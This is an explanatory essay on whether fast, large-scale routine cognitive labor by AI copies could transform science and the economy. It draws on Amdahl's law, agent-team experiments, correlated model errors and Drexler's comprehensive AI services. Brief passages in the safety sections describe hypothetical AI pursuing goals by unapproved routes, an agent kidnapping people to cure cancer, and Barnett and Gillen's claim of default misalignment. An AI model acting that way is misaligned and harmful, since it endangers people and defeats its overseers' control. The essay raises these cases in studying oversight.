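# Can fast, large-scale routine cognitive labor by AI transform science and the economy without new ideas?

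## The claim and the words it depends on

Routine cognitive labor is mental work that some people already know how to do reliably, however much skill it takes. Examples include writing standard software, auditing a company's accounts and translating a contract. AI systems do a growing amount of this work. Unlike human workers, they can be copied by anyone with enough computer chips, and the copies can run side by side at high speed. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much fast, plentiful routine labor alone would change science and the economy. Some expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Others expect the gains to stall, either because faster mental work doesn't shorten experiments or because progress requires new ideas and good judgment about what to try.

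Systematic reviews in medicine are an example of what the optimists have in mind. A systematic review collects every study that bears on a medical question and pools the results by a standard procedure. Reviewers screen thousands of abstracts, extract the data and judge each study's risk of bias. Many reviews take over a year. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes the use of otto-SR, a workflow built on language models, for all three tasks. In a screening test, otto-SR found 96.7 percent of the studies that belonged in the reviews, compared with 81.7 percent for graduate-level human researchers, and was about as good as they were at excluding irrelevant studies. It extracted data with 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 79.7 percent for people.

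The team then used otto-SR to redo and update all 12 reviews in one issue published by the organization Cochrane, which meant screening 146,276 citations. The job took two days. It would have taken people about 12 work-years, according to a conference abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may be newer than those reviews. After people checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

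Medical conclusions changed here because somebody applied the usual review method again, more completely and much faster. The claim is that doing the same across all the work people know how to do would add up to an enormous change. The example is limited, though, because a review can only pool trials that somebody has already run.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

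1. Much of the work in science and the economy is of kinds that people already know how to do.
2. AI copies can do that work far faster, more cheaply and in greater quantity.
3. Far more of it would produce very large results.
4. What remains undone would not cap those results.

It would follow that AI could transform science and the economy without supplying any new ideas. People can keep having new ideas at their usual pace, and the question is whether adding a large amount of familiar kinds of work would be enough to transform both.

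The premises can fail separately. Someone who accepts that most work is familiar and that AI can do it cheaply might still doubt premise 3. A hundred times as many systematic reviews may not be worth much, for example, because a second review of the same trials adds little. Someone else might agree that the extra work is valuable but doubt premise 4 because of a bottleneck, or weak link, which is a necessary task that stays slow or scarce and so limits the whole, however fast the other tasks become. Waiting for patients in a trial to get better or worse is one example. Another is perhaps research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Most of the serious disagreement is about premise 4.

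### Three meanings of "routine"

Economists mostly use "routine" in a narrower sense. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why demand for educated workers rose as computers spread. They called a task routine if machines can accomplish it by "following explicit programmed rules". Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check are not, because nobody could write down the rules that most adults follow when they do these things. Autor and colleagues took this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

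This definition suited the computers of the time, which executed stored instructions. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, only in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they can learn a task without anyone stating its rules, so the 2003 definition no longer marks the limit of what machines can do.

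In ordinary speech "routine" means repetitive, often with a hint that the work is low-skilled. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Autor and colleagues themselves wrote "routine (repetitive)" in the abstract of an earlier working paper. But a lot of skilled work follows known procedures, and there is plenty of badly paid work, such as clearing tables in a busy restaurant, that no one has managed to reduce to rules.

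In the claim about AI, "routine" has to mean that some person or organization can already do the job reliably. It doesn't matter whether anyone can state the rules or whether the job is dull. City driving and systematic reviews are both routine in this sense. This makes premise 1 much easier to accept than it would be under the economists' definition.

It also means statistics about "routine work" need careful interpretation. Autor and colleagues found that the US economy's labor input of routine tasks declined from the 1970s on, while its input of nonroutine analytic and interactive tasks grew. Their examples of these nonroutine tasks include responding to discrepancies and coordinating other people's activities, which very many people know how to do. The finding therefore doesn't show that familiar work is running out.

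### New results, new methods and new questions

"Without new ideas" is as ambiguous as "routine". Work can produce a new result, which is a fact or product nobody had before. It can also require a method that nobody yet has, or answer a question nobody had thought to ask. Work that needs a new method or answers a new question isn't routine, but work that only produces a new result can be. Each weather forecast, for example, is a new result produced by routine work.

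Three cases test how well these distinctions hold up.

Suppose a laboratory uses a standard protocol to sequence the genome of a beetle that nobody has sequenced before. This is routine labor, even though the result is new and may be surprising, because the method is established and biologists have already asked the same question about many other species. Much of science is like this. Astronomers have long measured the positions of one star after another, and chemists the boiling points of one compound after another. If the protocol fails on this beetle and somebody has to devise a way around the problem, the work is no longer routine. The decision to sequence the beetle isn't counted as part of the routine labor either.

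Turning a known proof into a form that a computer can check looks just as clear at first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The work took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof, which Richard Taylor had helped with. The mathematics was known, and the main thing missing was the labor of writing it out.

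A larger project of the same kind is a less clear-cut example. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry together with a proof that the list is complete. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were misprints or similarly minor, but 34 were serious enough to need resolving. The project also produced a new result in group theory. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had to take an alternative route to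 one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, because of an issue in a published argument.

So a proof that everyone regarded as known was not wholly known. Nearly all of this work, by volume, was routine, but it would have remained incomplete without the small part that wasn't. This mixture is probably typical of large projects, so it seems better to classify the tasks within a job as routine or non-routine than to classify the whole job.

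Combining two known techniques for the first time is harder still to classify as routine work or a new idea. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) discusses research on why AI might be good at making such combinations. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master only a shrinking share of it, so a system with knowledge of many fields may find combinations that no specialist would. His examples include GNoME, an AI system for discovering new materials, and software that plans the steps for synthesizing a chemical.

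Combining two techniques is routine if the output of one feeds straight into the other, because anyone competent in both would know how to proceed, even if nobody has done it before. If combining them takes an adaptation that practitioners of neither technique know how to make, the method is new. A person may think of the pairing in a flash of insight, but a machine may find it by trying every pair on a list, which is a known procedure. This routine search can still produce an *unanticipated solution*, one that reaches the goal in a way the people who set the task did not foresee.

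The claim's meaning depends on where one draws the line between routine work and new ideas. If every combination of old techniques counts as routine, premise 1 covers most of science, but "without new ideas" then means very little, since most new ideas are combinations of older ones. Counting fewer combinations as routine makes the claim more substantive but harder to defend.

### Kuhn's normal science

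Thomas Kuhn made a claim close to premise 1 in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists spend most of their time extending a paradigm, an accepted achievement such as Newton's mechanics that a field treats as the model for further work. He called this normal science. "Mopping-up operations are what engage most scientists throughout their careers," he wrote. These scientists determine facts that matter to the paradigm, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and clear up ambiguities in the theory. Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles such as jigsaws, because the solver can assume that a solution exists and rules limit what counts as one.

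If most scientists work on problems defined by accepted frameworks, then revolutionary insight is a small part of their daily work, which supports the premise. But normal science differs from routine labor. Kuhn explained that scientists can often anticipate the outcome of a normal research problem in detail, while the way to achieve it "remains very much in doubt".

His account of the moon's orbit shows the difference. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists tried to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws and failed. They knew the question and the theory, and they could observe the motion they were trying to derive. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation. Then in 1750 one of them discovered how to apply the existing laws successfully. This was normal science, and what had been missing was a method. It isn't clear that a thousand more people doing calculations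 they already knew how to do would have found it.

Other passages in Kuhn suit the claim better. He noted that scientists could get some data simply by taking more measurements with an existing instrument, or by computing ephemerides, the tables of planets' future positions. Such data are "often just as significant" as the results scientists do pursue, but scientists regularly spurn the work because it repeats what others have done. They regard routine applications of theory, such as computing the properties of lenses, as "hack work" for engineers and technicians. If Kuhn was right, there is useful work that people know how to do but leave undone because it's boring and wins nobody a reputation, and AI copies could take it on.

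Kuhn's account gives less reason to expect progress on the problems people most want solved. In his view, a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle at all, because it may have no solution. Scientific fields progress quickly partly because they choose problems they can expect to solve, so their record on those problems is a poor guide to the rest. Normal science, Kuhn wrote, "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory". He also thought that resolving extraordinary problems, the ones that don't fit the paradigm, might be what makes science so worthwhile. These problems arise only after normal research has prepared the way, so faster normal research might raise them sooner, but someone would still have to solve them.

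It's also worth remembering that Kuhn was a historian making a judgment, drawn largely from physics, chemistry and astronomy. He didn't count anyone's hours.

### How large is "transformative"?

"Transformative" has a fairly demanding definition in this debate. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant a change of "extremely large magnitude", because people call many lesser technologies transformative.

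Karnofsky also offered a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of several ways. One is to do all the work that human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that brings about such a transition. Another is to perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that accounted for over half of the world's wages in 2016. Karnofsky deliberately left open that a system might be transformative while lacking many human abilities, which is why the question about routine labor makes sense.

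The wage test measures what AI can do, while the definition concerns its effects. Karnofsky thought that AI that passed the test would quite likely meet the definition too, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. For passing the test to lead to meeting the definition, premises 3 and 4 would have to hold.

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, because the industrial revolution raised the growth rate to something like 10 to 20 times its level before 1700. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 percent it doubles in under three. But Jones applies the same tenfold standard to any outcome of interest, including narrow ones such as survival with a particular disease. Tenfold faster progress in one field is a much smaller change than a tenfold rise in economic growth.

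The claim therefore has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that fast, plentiful routine labor would bring large gains: better medical evidence, cheaper software, and several times faster progress in a few fields of science. The strong version is that it would bring transformation in the sense above.

A calculation from Jones shows how far apart the two can be. He models research as a set of tasks and combines their outputs with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that the weakest values dominate. He assumes that two-thirds of research spending goes on human labor at the start. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at every task they perform, and that people still do a fraction ρ of the research tasks they do now. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

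1 / (⅔ × ρ)²

If machines take over a quarter of the human tasks, so that ρ is 0.75, progress runs four times as fast. This would be a remarkable gain, but a tenfold speedup requires taking over slightly more than half of the tasks. At 90 percent, the factor is 225. These are upper limits, since no real machine is infinitely productive and faster AI won't speed up telescopes and centrifuges. The factors also depend heavily on the choice of average, and would be larger with weaker bottlenecks. But the calculation suggests that the strong version of the claim depends mostly on how much of the work AI can take over, and less on how well it does that work.

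### Why AI safety researchers care

The answer also affects how much people would have to trust advanced AI to benefit from it. If most of the value lies in work that people already know how to do, they can specify in advance how it should be done and check whether an AI system did it that way. Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, in which many bounded services together do what a general agent would do, appeals largely because of this possibility. Critics reply that hard science needs steps nobody can foresee. A system that is free to reach a goal by any route may find one its users didn't anticipate and wouldn't have approved.

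Checking works best for formal proofs. Cureton and colleagues describe how Lean's kernel, a small, fixed program, verified every logical step of the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the 43.1 million lines. Few other kinds of work have such a checker. The systematic reviews needed two people to go over each discrepancy. Even in mathematics, familiar methods don't guarantee quick checking. Anthropic recounts that before Lean, experts needed months to verify the 129 pages of Wiles's proof.

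## What speed and parallel copies add, and what they cannot

Premise 2 is that AI copies can do familiar work far faster, more cheaply and in greater quantity than people can. Speed and numbers are different advantages, and some projects can use only one of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated them separately in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways for a system to far outperform human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't.

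The claim about routine labor requires AI to be fast and numerous but not qualitatively smarter than people, because each copy only has to do what some person can already do. Bostrom did think any of the three forms could eventually lead to the others. For example, a huge, fast workforce might do the AI research that produces a qualitatively smarter system. But this assumes that familiar kinds of work are enough to get AI research that far.

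### How many copies there could be

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, and developers can use the same chips for both, so a company that has just trained a model can run a great many copies of it. *How large of an army could you make*, an online post, estimates how many. Let X be the computation used in training, Y the computation one copy needs to do a year of human work, and Z the number of days training took. The chips can perform X/Z of computation per day, so the copies together do X/(YZ) years of work per day. For 2050, the post estimates a million copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The result depends heavily on Y. The post assumes that a second of human-level thought takes 10¹⁷ operations, but notes that Karnofsky used 10¹⁴, which would let the same chips do a thousand times as much work.

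Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects similar numbers much sooner. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he estimated that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If the work divided perfectly, every million instances would then equal 10 to 100 million people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6 percent of its computing power.

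Both of these are forecasts about future systems. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much work OpenAI's existing chips could do. It put GPT-5's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. A person thinking at 380 words per minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This figure already includes speed, so multiplying it by 10 or 100 again would count speed twice. It also covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

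A workforce of 7 million is small compared with the world's. The estimate for OpenAI assumed that the company had 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running models. A later Epoch AI essay, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If all of them did this kind of work equally efficiently, the 7 million would become roughly 290 million, still less than a tenth of the world's workforce.

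### What one copy can do

These sums assume that a copy can stand in for a person on familiar work. Some of the best evidence that it can comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across the field. The paper describes these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends an existing result. A typical one takes a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring specialties considerably longer. One problem, adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, took an author of the original paper about a day.

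OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right, at a total cost of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several other answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The one real failure was on a problem that required finding an equation to produce a given curve, which no other model solved either. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, and they couldn't rule out that some answers had leaked through contributors' use of AI tools. Even so, the result strongly supports premise 2 for this kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about the rest of a physicist's job, since a calculation this well defined usually comes late in a project, after somebody has found a question worth asking.

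The cost is much higher when nobody knows a method that works. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at something like $10,000 per success, and the other models resolved none. These results aren't a hard limit, since Astra disproved a third conjecture in a run that cost $405, and AI agents have solved much more famous problems.

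The physics results also allow an update to Epoch AI's calculation. GPT-6 Astra wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem and read about 730,000, mostly rereading the same material. Suppose each problem is a day of expert work. Then 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for about a billion expert-days if only the writing counts, or 25 million if the reading counts fully. Reading a token takes much less computation than writing one, so the real number is probably in between. Both figures are above Epoch AI's central estimate, but they apply only to tidy, self-contained problems, and GPT-6 Astra may need more computation per token than GPT-5 did.

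There is less evidence on speed, and estimates depend partly on which human activity the model is compared with. The post on AI armies cites an estimate that an older language model could write about 1,050 times as fast as a person types. But people think far faster than they type, and the same model is only about 110 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure for human thinking. Agents also spend time running programs, reading the results and correcting mistakes. On the end-to-end research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took a median of about an hour, and more than five hours on the slowest 5 percent.

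### Amdahl's law

Faster labor shortens a project only if labor is what takes the time. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl first proposed as an argument about computer processors, makes this exact. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI can accelerate steps that make up a share p of it. The other steps take 1 − p. If AI does its steps s times as fast, they take p/s instead of p, so the project now takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

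speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the time that AI can accelerate (p) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 7.9 | 25.2 | 33.3 |

If AI can accelerate only half of a project, it makes little difference whether the AI is 10 or 100 times as fast as a person. If it can accelerate 97 percent, raising the AI's speed from 10 to 100 times a person's more than triples the project's overall speed-up. A tenfold overall speed-up, the usual standard for "transformative", requires AI to accelerate about 91 percent of the project (p ≈ 0.91) if it is 100 times as fast as a person. At Amodei's lower figure of 10 times, AI would have to accelerate every step (p = 1).

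Here p is a share of elapsed time, not of working hours. A biologist might spend two days analyzing data after waiting three weeks for cells to grow. Even instant analysis would shorten that project by less than a tenth.

Jones's formula from the previous section gives a larger speedup than Amdahl's law. If machines take over half of the human research tasks and become infinitely productive, progress runs nine times as fast in Jones's model, but only twice as fast under Amdahl's law with p at 0.5. Most of the difference arises because people and money can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones in Jones's model, so each remaining task gets more resources. This is realistic for tasks like building equipment or recruiting patients, but more resources don't help if the remaining task is waiting for the cells.

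### Why copies can't always replace speed

Amdahl's law uses a single number, s, for how fast the AI works. Adding copies raises s, but coordination usually takes up some of their effort. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) therefore replaces s with N × E, where N is the number of agents and E is the fraction of their effort left after coordination. In its example of a code review, agents can share 80 percent of the work and lose a fifth of their effort to coordination. Four agents then finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and 16 agents 3.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the review more than five times as fast, because the other 20 percent of the work can't be shared.

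The harder problem is that many steps depend on the result of the previous one. The post on AI armies illustrates this with a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A billion people with one second each could not solve it, but one person with a billion seconds, about 31 years, should find it easy. Research often builds on earlier research, so a thousand copies may achieve much less than one copy that thinks a thousand times as fast.

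*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, giving both the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations separately, teams with a lead agent did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in a version of Minecraft, every type of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. When crafting a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could see both, so only the third agent did anything useful. Averaged across all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

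The models in this experiment are now well behind the best ones. The fixed budget matters more for interpreting the results, because Kim and colleagues tested what happens when agents divide up a given amount of computation, while the optimists expect AI companies to add computation to run more copies. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams with larger budgets beat single agents on long programming tasks, but at three to seven times the cost.

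Coordination accounts for some of that overhead. Brooks's law, from the software engineer Fred Brooks, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *s³* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, points out that if each of N agents sends a message to all the others, the team must handle N(N − 1) deliveries. That is 90 for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred.

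In practice, the communication overhead may be somewhat smaller. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs by teams of up to 16 coding agents. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, but much of this growth came from a single round of introductions. It leveled off in the largest teams as agents switched to broadcasts. On one task, making the agents share files cut the number of tokens they wrote by about 42 percent.

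Other failures had little to do with the volume of messages. Destefanis and Aste also split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, one step each. All ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it, apparently because the decision lay between two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. A single agent doing all eight steps would at least have had to choose a rounding method.

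Copies also duplicate each other's work. Economists account for this in growth models with a "stepping on toes" term, which makes research output proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much. Kim and colleagues estimated from the similarity of agents' outputs that more than one agent carried out 41 to 50 percent of subtasks. Some of this overlap is useful because it can catch mistakes, but only if the copies make different ones.

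### Shared errors

When many people estimate a quantity independently, averaging their answers cancels much of the error. Copies of one model are much less independent. Suppose that each of N estimates has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. Their sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρσ², and averaging divides the total by N², so the variance of the average is

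σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent errors it would be σ²/N. The copies are therefore worth only this many independent estimators:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent estimators.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured ρ on questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can easily look up. The median across 15 models was 0.906, which makes 30 copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. Averaging 30 copies' answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, compared with the 74 to 79 percent reduction expected if their errors had been independent and centered on the right answer. Letting the copies debate for three rounds made them agree much more closely but barely changed their shared error.

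These were small models, but there isn't much evidence so far that better ones, or a mixture of models from different companies, would make more varied mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies.

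Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but there was no reliable way to tell which answer that was.

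### Copies with a checker

Extra copies are worth much more when something can check their work automatically. Then nobody needs to average the answers, and one success is enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 12 tasks of this kind, including writing fast code for graphics chips and turning a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts scores roughly

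μ + σ√(2 ln N)

for large N. This never stops growing, but it grows very slowly. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 raises the expected best score by only about 1.3 standard deviations. In the experiments, 50 independent agents already got 81 to 100 percent of the gain that 100 agents did.

Putting all the agents in one team didn't work well either. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. The best general approach was to run ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared their findings on a forum, and keep the best team's result. This approach beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. On the proof task, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of the ten teams scored 54.8. So agents gain a lot from sharing findings, at least in small groups.

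In at least one case, extra copies helped more than extra time to think in sequence. On a machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost, scored 5.4 points higher than one agent working for six. Greater speed helps only if an agent can keep making progress, and the single agents had mostly stopped improving after six hours.

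The largest team of AI agents on record worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group that produced OpenAI's solution had about ten thousand agents running at once. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group would work on, moved agents between problems, and passed insights between groups. They never tried a single agent on the problem, so it's hard to know how much the ten thousand copies contributed.

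## Comprehensive AI services: research as a set of bounded tasks

Before thousands of AI copies can share a project, somebody has to divide it into tasks. OpenAI's researchers did some of this for the Navier–Stokes problem by deciding which version of it each group of agents would work on. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that research in general divides well into bounded tasks, and that AI systems assigned those tasks could together do all of it. This model, comprehensive AI services, is probably the most detailed account of how bounded AI tasks could add up to very rapid progress. Other researchers think large scientific projects are harder to divide.

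### From bounded tasks to recursive improvement

Drexler accepted that an "intelligence explosion" was possible but did not think it needed a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that machines better than people at designing machines would set off such an explosion. Later writers, including Bostrom, mostly imagined a single agent at the center of it, and this picture was common when Drexler was writing.

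Drexler started from the observation that AI research consists of many technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. Turning the research into products adds more, including consulting users, testing and customer service. These tasks are loosely coupled, so people doing one of them may need the results of the others but not the skills. For example, a chip designer doesn't have to know how to build a benchmark.

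Drexler assumed that advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, a bit at a time, including the parts of AI research that people still do. As AI takes over more of this research, it helps to produce better AI tools, which take over still more. The progress from each hour of human effort then rises "without obvious bound". In this form of recursive improvement, some systems build others, so no system has to modify itself, and people can test each product before they use it.

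The same reasoning extends to the rest of the economy. Interpreting what a client wants from a new AI service, then suggesting, building, testing and upgrading an implementation, are all bounded tasks. A system that automates them can supply new services on request, such as translation or aircraft design. Drexler considers this ability general intelligence, even though no single component has it.

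His main evidence that such a division of labor can work is that human organizations already depend on it. A chemical company needs people who understand organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations, but it doesn't need anyone who has mastered all four. People can learn each of these fields mostly without the others, and coordinating the specialists overlaps only a little with their work.

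Drexler also cited a translation system from 2017, in which a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few "expert" networks chosen from thousands. The experts had the same design and specialized during training, although translating a sentence doesn't look like a job with separable parts. This is weaker evidence about research, because the system could learn its division of labor from a great many examples, while a research manager often has to divide up a project that nobody has done before.

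### An engineering design, split into services

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. Suppose a company wants a new surgical robot. Under his scheme, the work would go roughly like this:

1. A conversational service talks to surgeons and engineers, and turns their words, sketches and references to earlier machines into a description of what they want.
2. A second service translates the description into formal specifications, such as the robot's size and range of motion, and revises them as the conversation continues.
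3. A design service generates candidate robots, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and tries again. It stores good partial designs in a library for later projects.
4. Other systems screen the results and compare them with competing designs. The company builds one, and experience with it informs later designs.

Other services develop and upgrade the design systems. Each step would probably split into narrower services, since designing a circuit takes very different methods from designing a mechanical arm. Drexler pointed out that human engineers already organize design in much the same way. A single general system would have to do the same tasks internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

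The third step can reach an unanticipated solution and still be routine labor, provided that engineers already know how to generate, simulate and score the candidates. But if the requirements are wrong, the best design that meets them will be wrong too. One mechanical engineer has said that for a new device like a surgical robot, the hard part is usually working out the requirements: which tools the robot must support, how far it must move and what it might collide with. Engineers know the requirements much better in more standardized fields, such as heating and ventilation. So services that rely on known methods are likely to do best where earlier projects have already established the requirements.

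Biomedical research is a harder case. Writers on AI risk have often used "cure cancer" as an example of a goal that a powerful agent might pursue disastrously, for example by kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replied that developers are unlikely to treat curing cancer as a single task. Developing even one therapy or diagnostic test takes separate skills in forming concepts, running experiments and analyzing data. Other people choose between competing proposals, manage the projects, review the results and treat the patients. Drexler expected AI to take over this work piece by piece, while people kept control of spending, animal and human experiments, and clinical use.

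### Bounded jobs can still need new ideas

Drexler's argument, if it succeeds, shows that AI could transform research without a general agent, but not that it could do so without new ideas. He assumed that AI will be able to automate every human task, including the inventive ones, and he explicitly allowed for AI that innovates in components, methods and ways of measuring performance. Even a service with a bounded job, such as developing training algorithms, may well need a method nobody has yet.

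One part of Drexler's report comes much closer to the claim about routine labor, because in it people supply the insights and machines do much of the rest. By 2019, software could already search for better network architectures, but people had to define the space of possibilities. Drexler expected that defining new search spaces and making fundamental innovations would depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought automating even fairly narrow kinds of search could greatly speed up implementing and testing people's ideas, though he didn't estimate by how much. He wrote that finding out what a new component is good for can be "routine, yet important".

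He also pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch, like a tile. A request goes to the service whose tile covers it. If it falls in a gap, it goes to a service that develops new services, which takes longer and needs a fuller description of the task. In this picture, premise 1 is that tiles for things people already know how to do cover much of the work, and the doubt about premise 4 is that important projects repeatedly include tasks that fall in the gaps.

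### One model for many services

Drexler pictured specialized systems providing specialized services. His report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, he thought the report's abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had gone in a direction he hadn't anticipated. A single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could adapt it to a bounded job through further training or instructions, so a general system could fill many focused roles.

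He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, because language models had shown that one system can have a very wide range of skills. This weakened his earlier argument that such agents would be too complex, though he didn't consider it decisive. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an organization of task-focused systems.

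Another revision concerns the cost of automation. The 2019 report can give the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so automation would spread gradually through the economy. A later critic used invented prices to show why a shared foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, changes this. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, then $2 trillion automates two tasks. If instead a foundation model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first trillion still automates only one task, but the second automates a thousand more. Real costs are far less tidy, but premise 2 could become true of a great many kinds of routine work at nearly the same time.

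A shared model also creates a problem for Drexler's scheme, which depends on independent services that criticize and test one another's work. If most services derive from a few foundation models, a fault in one model may appear in many services. Drexler held in 2023 that developers can make models more diverse through training and prompting. But the evidence that even different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes gives some reason to doubt how much diversity these methods will produce.

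Dividing the work can also do harm if the pieces are less separate than they look, as happened when eight agents shared a calculation and never agreed on how to round. A single model can now often do the whole job, which leaves less reason to divide it. So whether research tasks are loosely coupled has to be checked case by case, with an organization chart as only a rough guide.

### Barnett and Gillen's objection

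Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about what science requires. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that AI capable of large-scale science would by default pursue goals its makers didn't intend. The first part of their report, which covers what makes such science hard, is directly relevant to routine labor.

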